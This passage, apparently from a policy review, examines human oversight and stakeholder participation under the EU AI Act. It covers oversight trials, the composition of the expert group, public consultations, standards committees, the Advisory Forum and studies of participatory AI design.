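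These proposals are plausible, but the JRC did not test them. Its experiment showed that one arrangement failed, and the proposals came from interviews and workshops held afterwards. A company that adopts them should treat them as hypotheses and collect its own data.

### Whom the overseer works for

The deployer of a hiring system selects, trains and pays the overseer, and can move them to another post. Job applicants have no say in this. Under the AI Act, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation but has no right to have the overseer reconsider the decision. The GDPR has stronger safeguards for automated decisions, but Wilson and colleagues point out that these apply only if a decision is based "solely on automated processing". A company can try to avoid them by adding a human reviewer, but this fails if a court decides that the review was only a formality.

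The JRC's interviews suggest that many overseers would not act as advocates for applicants. After the experiment, the researchers spoke with 13 of the professionals, who distinguished between their own biases, those of their organisation and those of society. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but one would expect this answer from people bound by an employment contract.

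Human oversight therefore cannot replace participation. Even an excellent overseer protects applicants without giving them a say in how the system is used. A trade union or a tenants' association, by contrast, is accountable to the people it represents, who can replace its officers.

Overseers are also workers whose jobs the system has changed, and they may need a say of their own. When a recruiter goes from reading CVs to checking a machine's ranking of them, the employer has redesigned the job, much as the graphic workers in the UTOPIA project feared in the 1980s. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers who are "subject to" a system, but it isn't clear that this includes the people who operate it.

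### When overseers help design the interface

Stakeholders can help design the screen that the overseer uses. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three experts from psychology and computer science. Each group first oversaw an AI that had graded student tests, with 20 minutes to check the grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Many participants tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases where a single point mattered. Afterwards, the groups said they would have needed a clear idea of their role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. In a second session, they built a paper model of the interface they wanted, a method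 similar to the one used by the Scandinavian graphic workers.

The exercise gave the overseers real influence over a design, and it revealed problems that Article 14 doesn't mention, such as boredom. It did not measure whether overseers would catch more grading errors with the paper interfaces. To find out, a vendor would have to build a working version of one and test it.

The students whose tests needed grading did not take part in the grading workshops. They might have asked for a button to contest a grade, or for a warning when the AI marks down an unusual but correct solution. The JRC study has the same gap. Gaudeul and colleagues call their session with 14 fair-AI researchers a participatory design workshop, but nobody attended as a job seeker or borrower. Both activities can reasonably be called participatory if the term only requires that someone outside the core team took part. By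 the stricter definition, the grading workshops were participatory with respect to the overseers, because the overseers would use the result.

Affected people could help design oversight without much difficulty. For example, the blind applicants whose software produces oddly formatted CVs could help the vendor design a flag that asks the recruiter to open those CVs by hand. Their participation would support oversight because the recruiter would know where the ranking is likely to be wrong.

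### Checklists or trials

Someone will have to decide whether a system's oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods for deciding this that range from checklists to empirical trials.

An auditor can use a checklist based on Article 14 to check whether overseers have been told about automation bias, whether they have been trained, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, and auditors already work this way in other fields. But a company could satisfy every item and still have overseers who fail to notice problems. It is also unclear where the list should end, since one could always add an item on working hours or on the skills of the person hired.

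*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks each of the five abilities down into guiding questions for hiring software. Several can't be answered by ticking a box, such as which design choices counter automation bias, or how the company trains overseers to interpret the output. Others cover whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can correct rankings outside a few predefined situations, and whether their disagreements with the AI are used in later updates. An auditor can learn from the answers in some detail what the company has set up, but not how often it works.

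Testing whether human oversight catches errors requires people to use the system while someone counts their mistakes. Suppose the vendor of a hiring system gives recruiters 200 recommendations, 20 of which are deliberately wrong. A recruiter who accepts everything misses all 20, while one who rejects everything catches them but also discards 180 good recommendations. The vendor therefore has to count both missed errors and correct recommendations that recruiters override. It could also compare two versions of the screen. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) used this kind of design to simulate hiring decisions with biased AI recommendations, some with explanations and some without.

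Langer and colleagues acknowledge that trials need people who know how to run psychological studies, and that one study is often not enough. A result from a bank may not hold in a hospital, and nobody knows how often a company should repeat the trial after a software update or a change of staff. Fairness is even harder to test because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so experts might disagree about which 20 recommendations were wrong. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running a trial where a checklist gives no clear answer.

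They warn convincingly that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the company explains its choices only after an auditor asks. A small firm may also avoid a useful system because it can't tell whether its oversight is good enough.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the law should require testing of human oversight, citing the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A checklist would have recorded that the car had a human overseer and a means of taking control, but a trial with a few bored drivers might have revealed the problem.

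The final Act has no separate test for overseers, but it may require more than its critics assume. Under Article 9, a provider must test a high-risk system before launch to ensure that it complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. A provider that takes this seriously needs to include a measure of effective oversight among the metrics it sets in advance, and it probably cannot do so without watching people use the system.

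This argument is weak in that the vendor chooses the metric. It could measure only how fast the stop button works. It would also test its own volunteers, who may be more experienced and have far more time than the logistics company's recruiters. The Act requires the company to monitor the system in use, but not to test its overseers. A harmonised standard could specify what vendors have to measure and with what kind of people, which gives the people who write it considerable influence over what Article 14 will mean in practice.

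## Who took part in writing the rules

Writing the Guidelines or the Act's codes of practice gave people the same kind of influence as writing harmonised standards. The EU invited outsiders into all of this work, so its own consultations are evidence of how it practises the participation it recommends to others.

### The expert group's members

The Commission chose the expert group in June 2018 from nearly 500 applicants, according to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023). Metzinger (2019), a philosopher who belonged to the group, reported in slides that 23 of its 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He also noted that only four members were philosophers.

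Other counts differ a little. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 industry members, half the group, by including lobby associations as well as companies. Breton (2022), answering a question from Parliament on the Commission's behalf, gave the final membership as 50, with 23 from industry and 17 from academia. Of the remaining ten, six were from civil society and four from public bodies, so "10 from civil society" may be too high.

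Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too dominated by industry. She said the software company SAP in effect had three representatives: its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

The best defence of the arrangement comes from Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* points out that the group adopted documents by consensus, so no sector could impose its views. Any member could also write a dissenting opinion, and none did. But the rules provided for a vote if consensus failed, and industry held about half the seats, so members from outside industry had good reason to settle for a compromise.

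### What changed after 506 comments

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February 2019. It received 506 comments through an online form. The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Five ethical principles, including beneficence ("do good") | Four principles, without beneficence |
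| Ten requirements | Seven requirements, with societal and environmental well-being as a new one |
| Trustworthy AI has two components, and the first mixes law with ethics | Three components: lawful, ethical and robust |
| Advice to document trade-offs between objectives | A section on trade-offs, which says some systems should not go ahead in their current form |
| Summary: ensure stakeholders' participation in design and development | Summary: involve stakeholders throughout the life cycle |

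The final Ethics Guidelines give stakeholder participation slightly more prominence than the draft did. None of the draft's ten requirements was named after participation, but the final text has a short paragraph on it.

Smuha traces several of the other changes to the comments. Many people had complained that the draft confused ethical advice with legal duties, so the group set up a small legal task force to separate the two. The comments contradicted each other on other points, and some people found the tone too negative while others found it too optimistic. The group published a summary of the feedback and its response to it with the final text, which roughly meets IAP2's promise for "consult".

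### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His main example is the group's "red lines". He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and it disappeared along with "non-negotiable". Pachl said that the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had played a leading part in this.

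The group kept some of the topics in the final text, which lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as "critical concerns". But the group dropped the flat statement that certain uses are off limits.

Metzinger went further in an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". That comes close to calling the Guidelines a funding signal, although he was writing about the EU's investment plans, not grant applicants. He also called the Guidelines the best in the world on their subject. He proposed reserving 12.5% of the investment for a European ethics hub and a network of universities. This would have sent a good deal of money to his own profession, but that doesn't make his diagnosis wrong.

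Smuha replies that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so anyone who objects to that should complain to the Commission. She adds that the same experts called for binding rules in their June 2019 policy recommendations, where they asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. Floridi, another member, defended the Guidelines in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* as a clear benchmark for responsible development.

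Later events mostly support Smuha's view, since the Guidelines did not replace regulation. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the Guidelines appeared, and the Act bans social scoring, which had been on Metzinger's list.

It is harder to rule out that they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the Act. But the group's nine-month deadline, which members themselves criticised, is an innocent explanation for a pause of some months.

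The charge fits stakeholder involvement, which stayed in voluntary texts, better than it fits the Guidelines as a whole. This outcome alone does not show whether anyone intended it.

Industry did not win every argument. According to Klöver and Fanta, the draft's passage on long-term risks, such as machines that develop a morality of their own, was reduced to a footnote after Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group over it. Smuha confirms that members often did not divide by sector on the most disputed points. However, the sectors are less separate than the headcounts suggest. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a journalistic investigation, reports that Floridi and many other experts who advised the EU had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Seat counts can therefore overstate or understate industry's influence.

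### The European AI Alliance

The 506 comments were submitted through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened in June 2018. It had 2,656 members by February 2019 and over 3,500 later that year. Anyone could join, but members had to say which interest they wanted to represent. Rugani reproduces the options, which range from industry and trade unions to churches but do not include "people affected by AI". A benefit claimant could join in their own name but would still have to choose one of the listed interests.

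Rugani studied the Alliance through published documents and concluded that it "literally steered" the expert group's work. As evidence, he lists changes between the draft and the final text, including the new requirement on society and the environment. This shows that people had access, in that they could comment and the group read what they wrote, but comparing two published texts can't establish that the comments influenced the group's decisions. The group's own members had also asked for changes, as had the member states' representatives at a meeting in January 2019. Minutes showing that the group had rejected an idea before the consultation and accepted it afterwards would be better evidence of influence.

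It is also hard to point to anything that changed because of the 2020 consultation on the White Paper. The consultation drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals, 352 from business and 160 from civil society, a group that included 22 trade unions and 9 consumer organisations. Of the respondents, 42% wanted a new legal framework and only 3% thought existing law was fully sufficient. The Commission proposed a new law the next year, but it had already argued for one in the White Paper. A general ban on recognising people at a distance in public spaces was favoured by 28%, while the Commission proposed to ban only real-time use by the police, with exceptions. This doesn't show that the Commission ignored the public, since 28% is a minority.

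Individuals made up a much smaller share of the responses to a later consultation on how to interpret the Act's definition of AI and its bans. CEPS (2025), the think tank that analysed the responses, found that 47.2% came from industry organisations, providers and deployers, and 5.74% from ordinary citizens. It warned that the results might not fully represent everyone's interests. The two consultations categorised respondents differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the second had 88 questions, many of them on legal definitions, and people paid to answer such questions by their employer are more likely to finish.

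Rugani thinks the EU consults on AI more to collect expertise than to gain democratic legitimacy, because most citizens can hardly follow such a technical subject. That is a fair reason to ask specialists how to define an AI system, but not to exclude welfare claimants from discussing which errors in a welfare system are acceptable, a question they may understand better than the specialists do.

### The code for general-purpose models

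The Act also lets stakeholders help write codes of practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply. Under Article 56, the AI Office helps to draw up these codes. It may invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in the drafting, whereas civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

The first code of practice for general-purpose AI models appeared on 10 July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission, respondents to a preparatory consultation included model providers, firms that build on their models, academics, civil society and rights holders. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 registered participants could comment on three successive drafts. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised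 as privileged access.

Successive drafts of the code give some idea of who influenced it. Early drafts named large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most powerful models had to assess. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of optional risks, and civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested. Under the final code, these providers must again consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying risks, but they must always assess only four: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

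Civil society groups therefore saw every draft in time to object, and they may have won back part of what they had lost. But members of Parliament wanted the same thing and had other ways to apply pressure.

### The standards committee

Under Article 40, those who write the Act's harmonised standards should ensure balanced representation of interests and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. JTC 21 writes these standards. It is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.

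The national bodies send experts to the committee and vote on its drafts. European organisations for consumers and workers can attend and comment but not vote. The committee doesn't pay its experts, so each needs an employer willing to spare them for many days of meetings a year. This is easier for a large software company than for a tenants' association. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

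In the discussion Steele reports, Chiara Giovannini of the consumer body ANEC said industry experts often dominate standard-setting. She accepted that the system had worked well for refrigerators, but doubted that it suited problems such as algorithmic bias. Her doubt seems reasonable, because engineers can use measurements to agree on how hot a refrigerator's motor may get, but not to decide how many qualified applicants a CV-screening tool may wrongly reject.

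JTC 21 assigned risk management to the draft standard prEN 18228 and human oversight to prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. The work fell far behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip a final vote on standards that had passed the public enquiry, so that they could be ready by the end of 2026. These changes give participants fewer chances to object, which matters most to organisations that can't attend every meeting. The standards were still late when the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

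ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk that CEN and CENELEC have adopted, is a precedent for a standard that asks for stakeholder involvement. It builds on a general risk standard under which organisations should consult internal and external stakeholders at every step. But it is guidance, and it mainly concerns risks to the organisation, whereas Article 9 of the Act concerns risks to other people. A vendor that follows the guide is therefore not presumed to comply with Article 9. The draft standard prEN 18228 could turn this advice into a requirement to talk to the applicants a CV-screening tool will rank. Vendors that follow it would be presumed to comply only once the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal.

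### The Advisory Forum

The Act's permanent channel for outsiders is the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) sets out the rules in Article 67. The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, smaller and larger firms. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European standards organisations. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them, but neither has to follow them.

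The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission had not announced the members. In an open letter, ECNL (2026) and other signatories complained to the head of the AI Office that several requests for information had not received a sufficient answer. The Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants on 1 June 2026. By then, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the Forum had missed the chance to advise on the Digital Omnibus and on guidelines for high-risk systems.

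The Forum also came too late for most of its role in standard-setting. Under Article 40, the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a request for standards, but it sent CEN and CENELEC the main request for the AI Act in 2023, before the Forum existed.

ECNL counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. ECNL has a stake in this, as one of its staff is a member. The count is also rough, because many trade associations are non-profit too, which would make the true share smaller, while some academics and public bodies may defend the public interest without being counted.

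At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. With one of the two co-chairs, non-commercial members have a better position than civil society had in the expert group.

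The AI Office still largely set the agenda. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the Office presented possible subjects for advice, and the members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, along with the Forum's future work. The Office released the draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments the same day, but the Commission's account does not list it among the meeting's topics.

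## What studies of AI teams find about participation

AI teams that involve stakeholders usually ask them about the visible parts of a system, such as its screens, and rarely about the underlying model. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) provides the best baseline. It draws on 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and on interviews with 12 people who had written such papers.

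| What stakeholders could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

A model's objective is what it is trained to maximise, and a threshold is the score at which its output changes from "no" to "yes". In the city's fraud-flagging system, the threshold determines how many honest claimants get a visit from an investigator. A claimant who could comment only on the layout of the online form would have no influence over the number of visits.

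The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. A team that listened to claimants and then dropped the idea of using AI would probably not be among the 80. The other figures are harder to dismiss. Researchers who call their methods participatory presumably involve people more than most developers do, so the shares for AI projects in general are probably lower. But the sample would also miss a union or charity that helped to design a system and never wrote a conference paper about it.

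Some of the teams also used substitutes for the people affected. In one project, educators played the part of children to help design a robot, and in another, actors played patients. Other teams trained a model on people's choices and used its predictions as their votes. An interviewee who had built such a system to allocate resources found that participants started out thinking about their own access to the resources and ended up weighing other people's poverty. Votes predicted from their first answers would therefore not have matched their later views.

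### Whom companies involve, and why

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the aims that official guidance gives for stakeholder involvement with what companies do. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including the 2019 Guidelines and the AI Act. Of these organisations, 26 presented involvement as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people a system affects.

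The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of them in Europe, and interviewed ten. Each respondent answered most questions about one system they had worked on. The table shows some of their reasons for involving stakeholders.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To understand stakeholders' needs | 58% |
| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system more usable | 48% |
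| To fit customers' expectations better | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give a say to the people the system affects | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests are the main motive for involving stakeholders. This depends partly on how one reads the first two answers, since a developer could want to understand people's concerns without a commercial motive. But nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to meet clients' needs or find a market, which supports the commercial reading.

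Of the respondents, 32% expected their system to affect people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Teams that expected to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, but so few teams involved the public that the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

Timing limited what stakeholders could change. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which come after the team has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's aims together with its users or the people it would affect. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

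The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about it. This suggests that ordinary practice is worse than the survey indicates. The exact percentages are also less reliable because most respondents came from an online panel that pays for answers, and the researchers had to rely on respondents' accounts of their own work.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a larger review covering 161 studies of practitioners, is slightly more encouraging. It found that companies had begun to engage with outsiders such as end users, domain experts and the workers who label data, though these efforts often run into friction. None of these three groups necessarily includes people who, like the rejected job applicant, are affected by a system they never use.

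### What participation changed at LEGO

Elmqvist and colleagues, most of whom work at Aarhus University in Denmark, describe five cases in which participants had more influence than this. In one, researchers visited and held workshops with LEGO Group workers who measure bricks to find production errors. They learned that many measuring mistakes involved nearly symmetrical bricks, whose position is easy to misjudge. They proposed a camera system that would recognise each brick and show the worker where to measure it.

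The team demonstrated several ways to display this guidance, including augmented-reality glasses, which overlay images on what the wearer sees. The workers rejected the glasses and suggested ordinary computer displays instead. The team eventually built a display into the surface of the table. The researchers alone chose the AI methods.

The workers therefore helped to define the problem, and they changed the hardware. Only 8 of Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects set out to let stakeholders help define the problem. But the workers' choice also suited the engineers, because the software was much worse at recognising a brick in someone's hand than one lying still on a table. The case would be stronger evidence of influence if the workers' choice had made the engineers' job harder.

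Elmqvist and colleagues report that the workers needed to consult manuals and supervisors less with the prototype. The researchers acknowledge that the case had little to do with democracy in any deep sense, and nobody followed the workers for longer to see whether the benefits lasted.

Participants influenced the model more directly in a project with Danish schools. Students labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and the project used their labels to train a language model. They had to discuss what a sentence meant when Andersen wrote it, which literature students can do without knowing how a neural network works. Labelling data may be an easier way for outsiders to influence a model than choosing its architecture. A welfare office could similarly ask claimants which past cases an investigator had wrongly treated as suspicious, if it first removed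 the personal details.

### Cost, scale and timing

Most of the obstacles to participation are practical. For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates. One participant said that monthly meetings with community members would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. These costs are modest for a software company, but someone has to budget for them before the project starts.

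Teams are often shorter of time than of money. One interviewee admitted to Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Academics described relationships with communities that had to fit into a semester, or that depended on a grant they had not yet won. Industry researchers had to justify the work in terms of senior managers' targets. Even LEGO, with far more resources than a start-up, struggled to release workers for workshops because it was short of staff.

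Scale can also make it impractical to consult everyone affected. Another interviewee was designing a system that matched people on a platform with hundreds of thousands of members. Only a few hundred were available at any moment, and the best match depended on who they were. The team could not practically ask everyone, so it simulated the trade-offs and simplified people's preferences until a computer could handle them. A random sample of members could have discussed the general rules for matching, but they would still have needed time to learn how the system worked.

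Elmqvist and colleagues reply that early involvement saves money later, because a team that learns what people want before building avoids rework and resistance. Their best example is a start-up that sells local weather forecasts to farmers. Its maps looked blurred because they showed how uncertain each forecast was. In workshops, the company learned that farmers were used to sharp radar maps and might mistake the blur for poor quality, so it found a compromise between the two styles before release.

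The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Elmqvist and colleagues report no costs for the five cases and do not compare any of them with a similar project that skipped the early workshops. They chose only cases that included some participatory design and that one of them knew well, and they present the cases as illustrations. An ordinary user test might also have revealed that farmers disliked the maps or that LEGO's workers disliked the glasses, though perhaps later and at greater expense.

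Hollanek and colleagues make a related business case, citing a source that attributes over 85% of failed AI innovation projects to poorly formulated problems and flawed assumptions. Even if that figure is right, it supports thinking harder about the problem, which a team can do with or without outsiders.

The savings also depend on whether people can refuse the product. A company that ignores farmers or workers loses money when they cancel a subscription or stop using a pair of glasses. But a rejected applicant can't return the CV-screening tool, and a benefit claimant can't choose another welfare office. The prospect of less rework is therefore a fairly good reason to involve users and customers, whom companies already involve most. Involving people who are affected by a product but can't refuse it would have to save money in another way, such as by avoiding a lawsuit or fine.

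### Participation washing

Participation washing means presenting a project as participatory when the people involved give their time or knowledge but get little or no influence in return. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise a critique by Sloane and colleagues that distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Benefit claimants who label a thousand letters for the welfare office's AI system are participating through work, while those the office asks for their views on the system are being consulted. Neither role gives them a share in decisions, so the office would be participation washing if it advertised either as community control.

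Modest involvement is participation washing only when it is presented as giving people more influence than they had. LEGO's workers had no say in the AI methods, but Elmqvist and colleagues state this openly, so readers won't overestimate the workers' influence. Under IAP2's spectrum, an organiser who promises to collaborate and then only consults would be at fault for the same kind of overstatement.

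Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees argued that any participation is better than none. That is often true, because even a two-hour meeting can reveal a serious flaw. In the city's case, a short call to a women's shelter might do so. But Delgado and colleagues warn that some participation is worse than none, because it exploits people, reinforces existing inequalities or takes the place of something better. Suppose the city held one meeting about the wording of its claim form. If a tenants' association later asked to discuss how the system scores claims, an official could more easily refuse by saying that the city had already consulted claimants.

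Readers of a project report can check for participation washing by looking at what participants could change and what they did change, but many reports don't include enough detail to tell. Kallina and colleagues recommend separate terms for different kinds of involvement, so that a usability test with customers and a project shaped by an at-risk community have different names. Better terms would help honest teams describe their work, but a team could still exaggerate by choosing the more flattering term.

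### A compliance tool that asks about stakeholders

Hollanek and colleagues designed the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT) to bring participation into work that companies have to do anyway. *In-depth EU AI Toolkit*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes HEAT as step-by-step help with the documentation the Act requires. A product manager who opens HEAT to complete a risk-management file will therefore also find questions about stakeholders.

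When team members list the harms their system could cause, the HEAT tool directs them to a section on stakeholder engagement so that they can include marginalised groups in finding those harms. The section covers people who use the system or face its decisions, as well as regulators and civil society organisations. It advises teams to pay outsiders for their time. It also includes questions about whether participants could disagree, and whether they could refuse to take part without harming themselves or their communities.

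The vendor of the CV-screening tool could learn from this section that it should speak to blind applicants before deciding which risks are acceptable. HEAT also offers what its designers call "exit doors", real examples of companies that decided against using AI. One company chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. These examples address the choice of whether to use AI at all, which none of the 80 projects gave to stakeholders, although in the gambling example the company made the decision.

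*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes how academics in Britain and developers at an Italian AI company built HEAT. They met online every week for about a year and a half and held two longer design sessions in person. They chose a web application, which they could keep updating as approaches to the Act changed. They drafted a prototype on paper, then made a digital one to evaluate usability before building the full tool.

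An evaluation of usability can't show whether companies that use HEAT then involve applicants or change their products as a result. HEAT can export a team's answers as a PDF, so researchers could simply collect these files from several companies and count how many name both an outside group and a change it brought about. However, companies would have to volunteer their files, and those with little involvement to report would be least likely to.

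### Has the Act changed whom companies involve?

The Act could change practice even without requiring consultation. A provider that must identify risks to fundamental rights may decide it is easiest to ask the people who would bear them. Companies may also prepare for a rule before it applies, and Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to make use of this.

Few studies isolate the effect of EU rules. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 130 included participants from the United States and 62 included participants from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe. Most of the 161 relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. The review covers research only up to August 2025.

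Studies from 2026 that deal with the Act directly are small or answer a different question:

- *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey with 15 respondents. Most of their organisations were at an early or intermediate stage of responding to the Act, and only one had fully put its internal requirements into practice.
- *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows up three measures that a team carried out within eight weeks of a workshop: keeping logs, telling users that they are dealing with AI, and writing technical documentation. The logs suited the developers' own priorities, while the documentation was an extra burden.
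- *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) draws on eleven practitioners, mostly people who organise software teams. Its sample includes no pure developers, data scientists or compliance officers.
- Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Just over 1,500 mentioned the Act. Those on the pages describing models and data mainly claimed compliance or passed responsibility to whoever used the model next.

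A company can mostly carry out the measures in these studies, such as logs, notices and documents, with its own staff. One would expect this from the Act, since Ullstein and colleagues found that its articles contain almost none of the consultation mentioned in its recitals. It is too early to tell whether the Act has failed to encourage participation, because its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

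The closest thing to a test of regulation is a comparison in Kallina and colleagues' survey between systems for regulated and unregulated industries.

| Who took part | Regulated industries | Unregulated industries |
|---|---|---|
| The company's legal or compliance team | 59% | 29% |
| An external risk assessor | 17% | 2% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 17% | 5% |
| The general public | 3% | 5% |

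Only the first two differences remain statistically significant after the researchers correct for the number of comparisons. The third is suggestive, but it rests on about ten teams against three. Regulation thus seems to bring in lawyers and auditors more reliably than affected people. But the rules may not be the cause, because regulated industries may build riskier systems and might have hired more lawyers anyway.

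A better test would follow the same companies over time. Researchers could ask vendors of CV-screening tools whom they involve and what those people changed, then ask again after the high-risk rules take effect. Vendors that sell only outside the EU could be the comparison group. The rules have been postponed to December 2027, which leaves researchers a year to record what companies do before then.

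## How the principles enter EU research grants

The AI Act exempts much AI research, so a university that builds a prototype often has no duty under the Act to plan for human oversight or inform anyone. Its grant may be stricter. Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation funding programme for 2021–2027, covers both human oversight and stakeholder involvement in its application forms, expert panels and contracts, though in different places.

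### What the research exemption covers

Two paragraphs of Article 2 of the AI Act exempt research. The Digital Omnibus left both unchanged, as shown in AI Act Explorer's *Article 2*, an online copy with the amendments marked.

- **Article 2(6)** exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that psychologists build only to study how recruiters read CVs would qualify.
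- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This covers a company's prototype even if the company plans to sell it.

The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The city's engineers are probably exempt if they run a fraud-flagging prototype on last year's closed claims in a laboratory. To test it on new claims, they probably need an approved test plan and the claimants' informed consent under Articles 60 and 61. National authorities can inspect real-world tests without warning.

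The Omnibus allows more of these real-world tests. *Article 60* (AI Act Explorer) now also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 60a* (AI Act Explorer) lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, such as cars and aircraft. The wider rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

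*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act covers many more projects than AI researchers realize, and that its research exemptions do not fit the way they work. For example, a team that publishes its trained model online may be placing it on the market. Under Recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act when researchers use them, so a commercial CV-ranking tool does not become exempt because a university runs an experiment with it.

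It also isn't clear what counts as research. Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines the term in its binding provisions. The Commission proposed a definition for the GDPR in November 2025, in a different omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, stakeholders have asked for the Act's research exemptions to be clarified in more detail.

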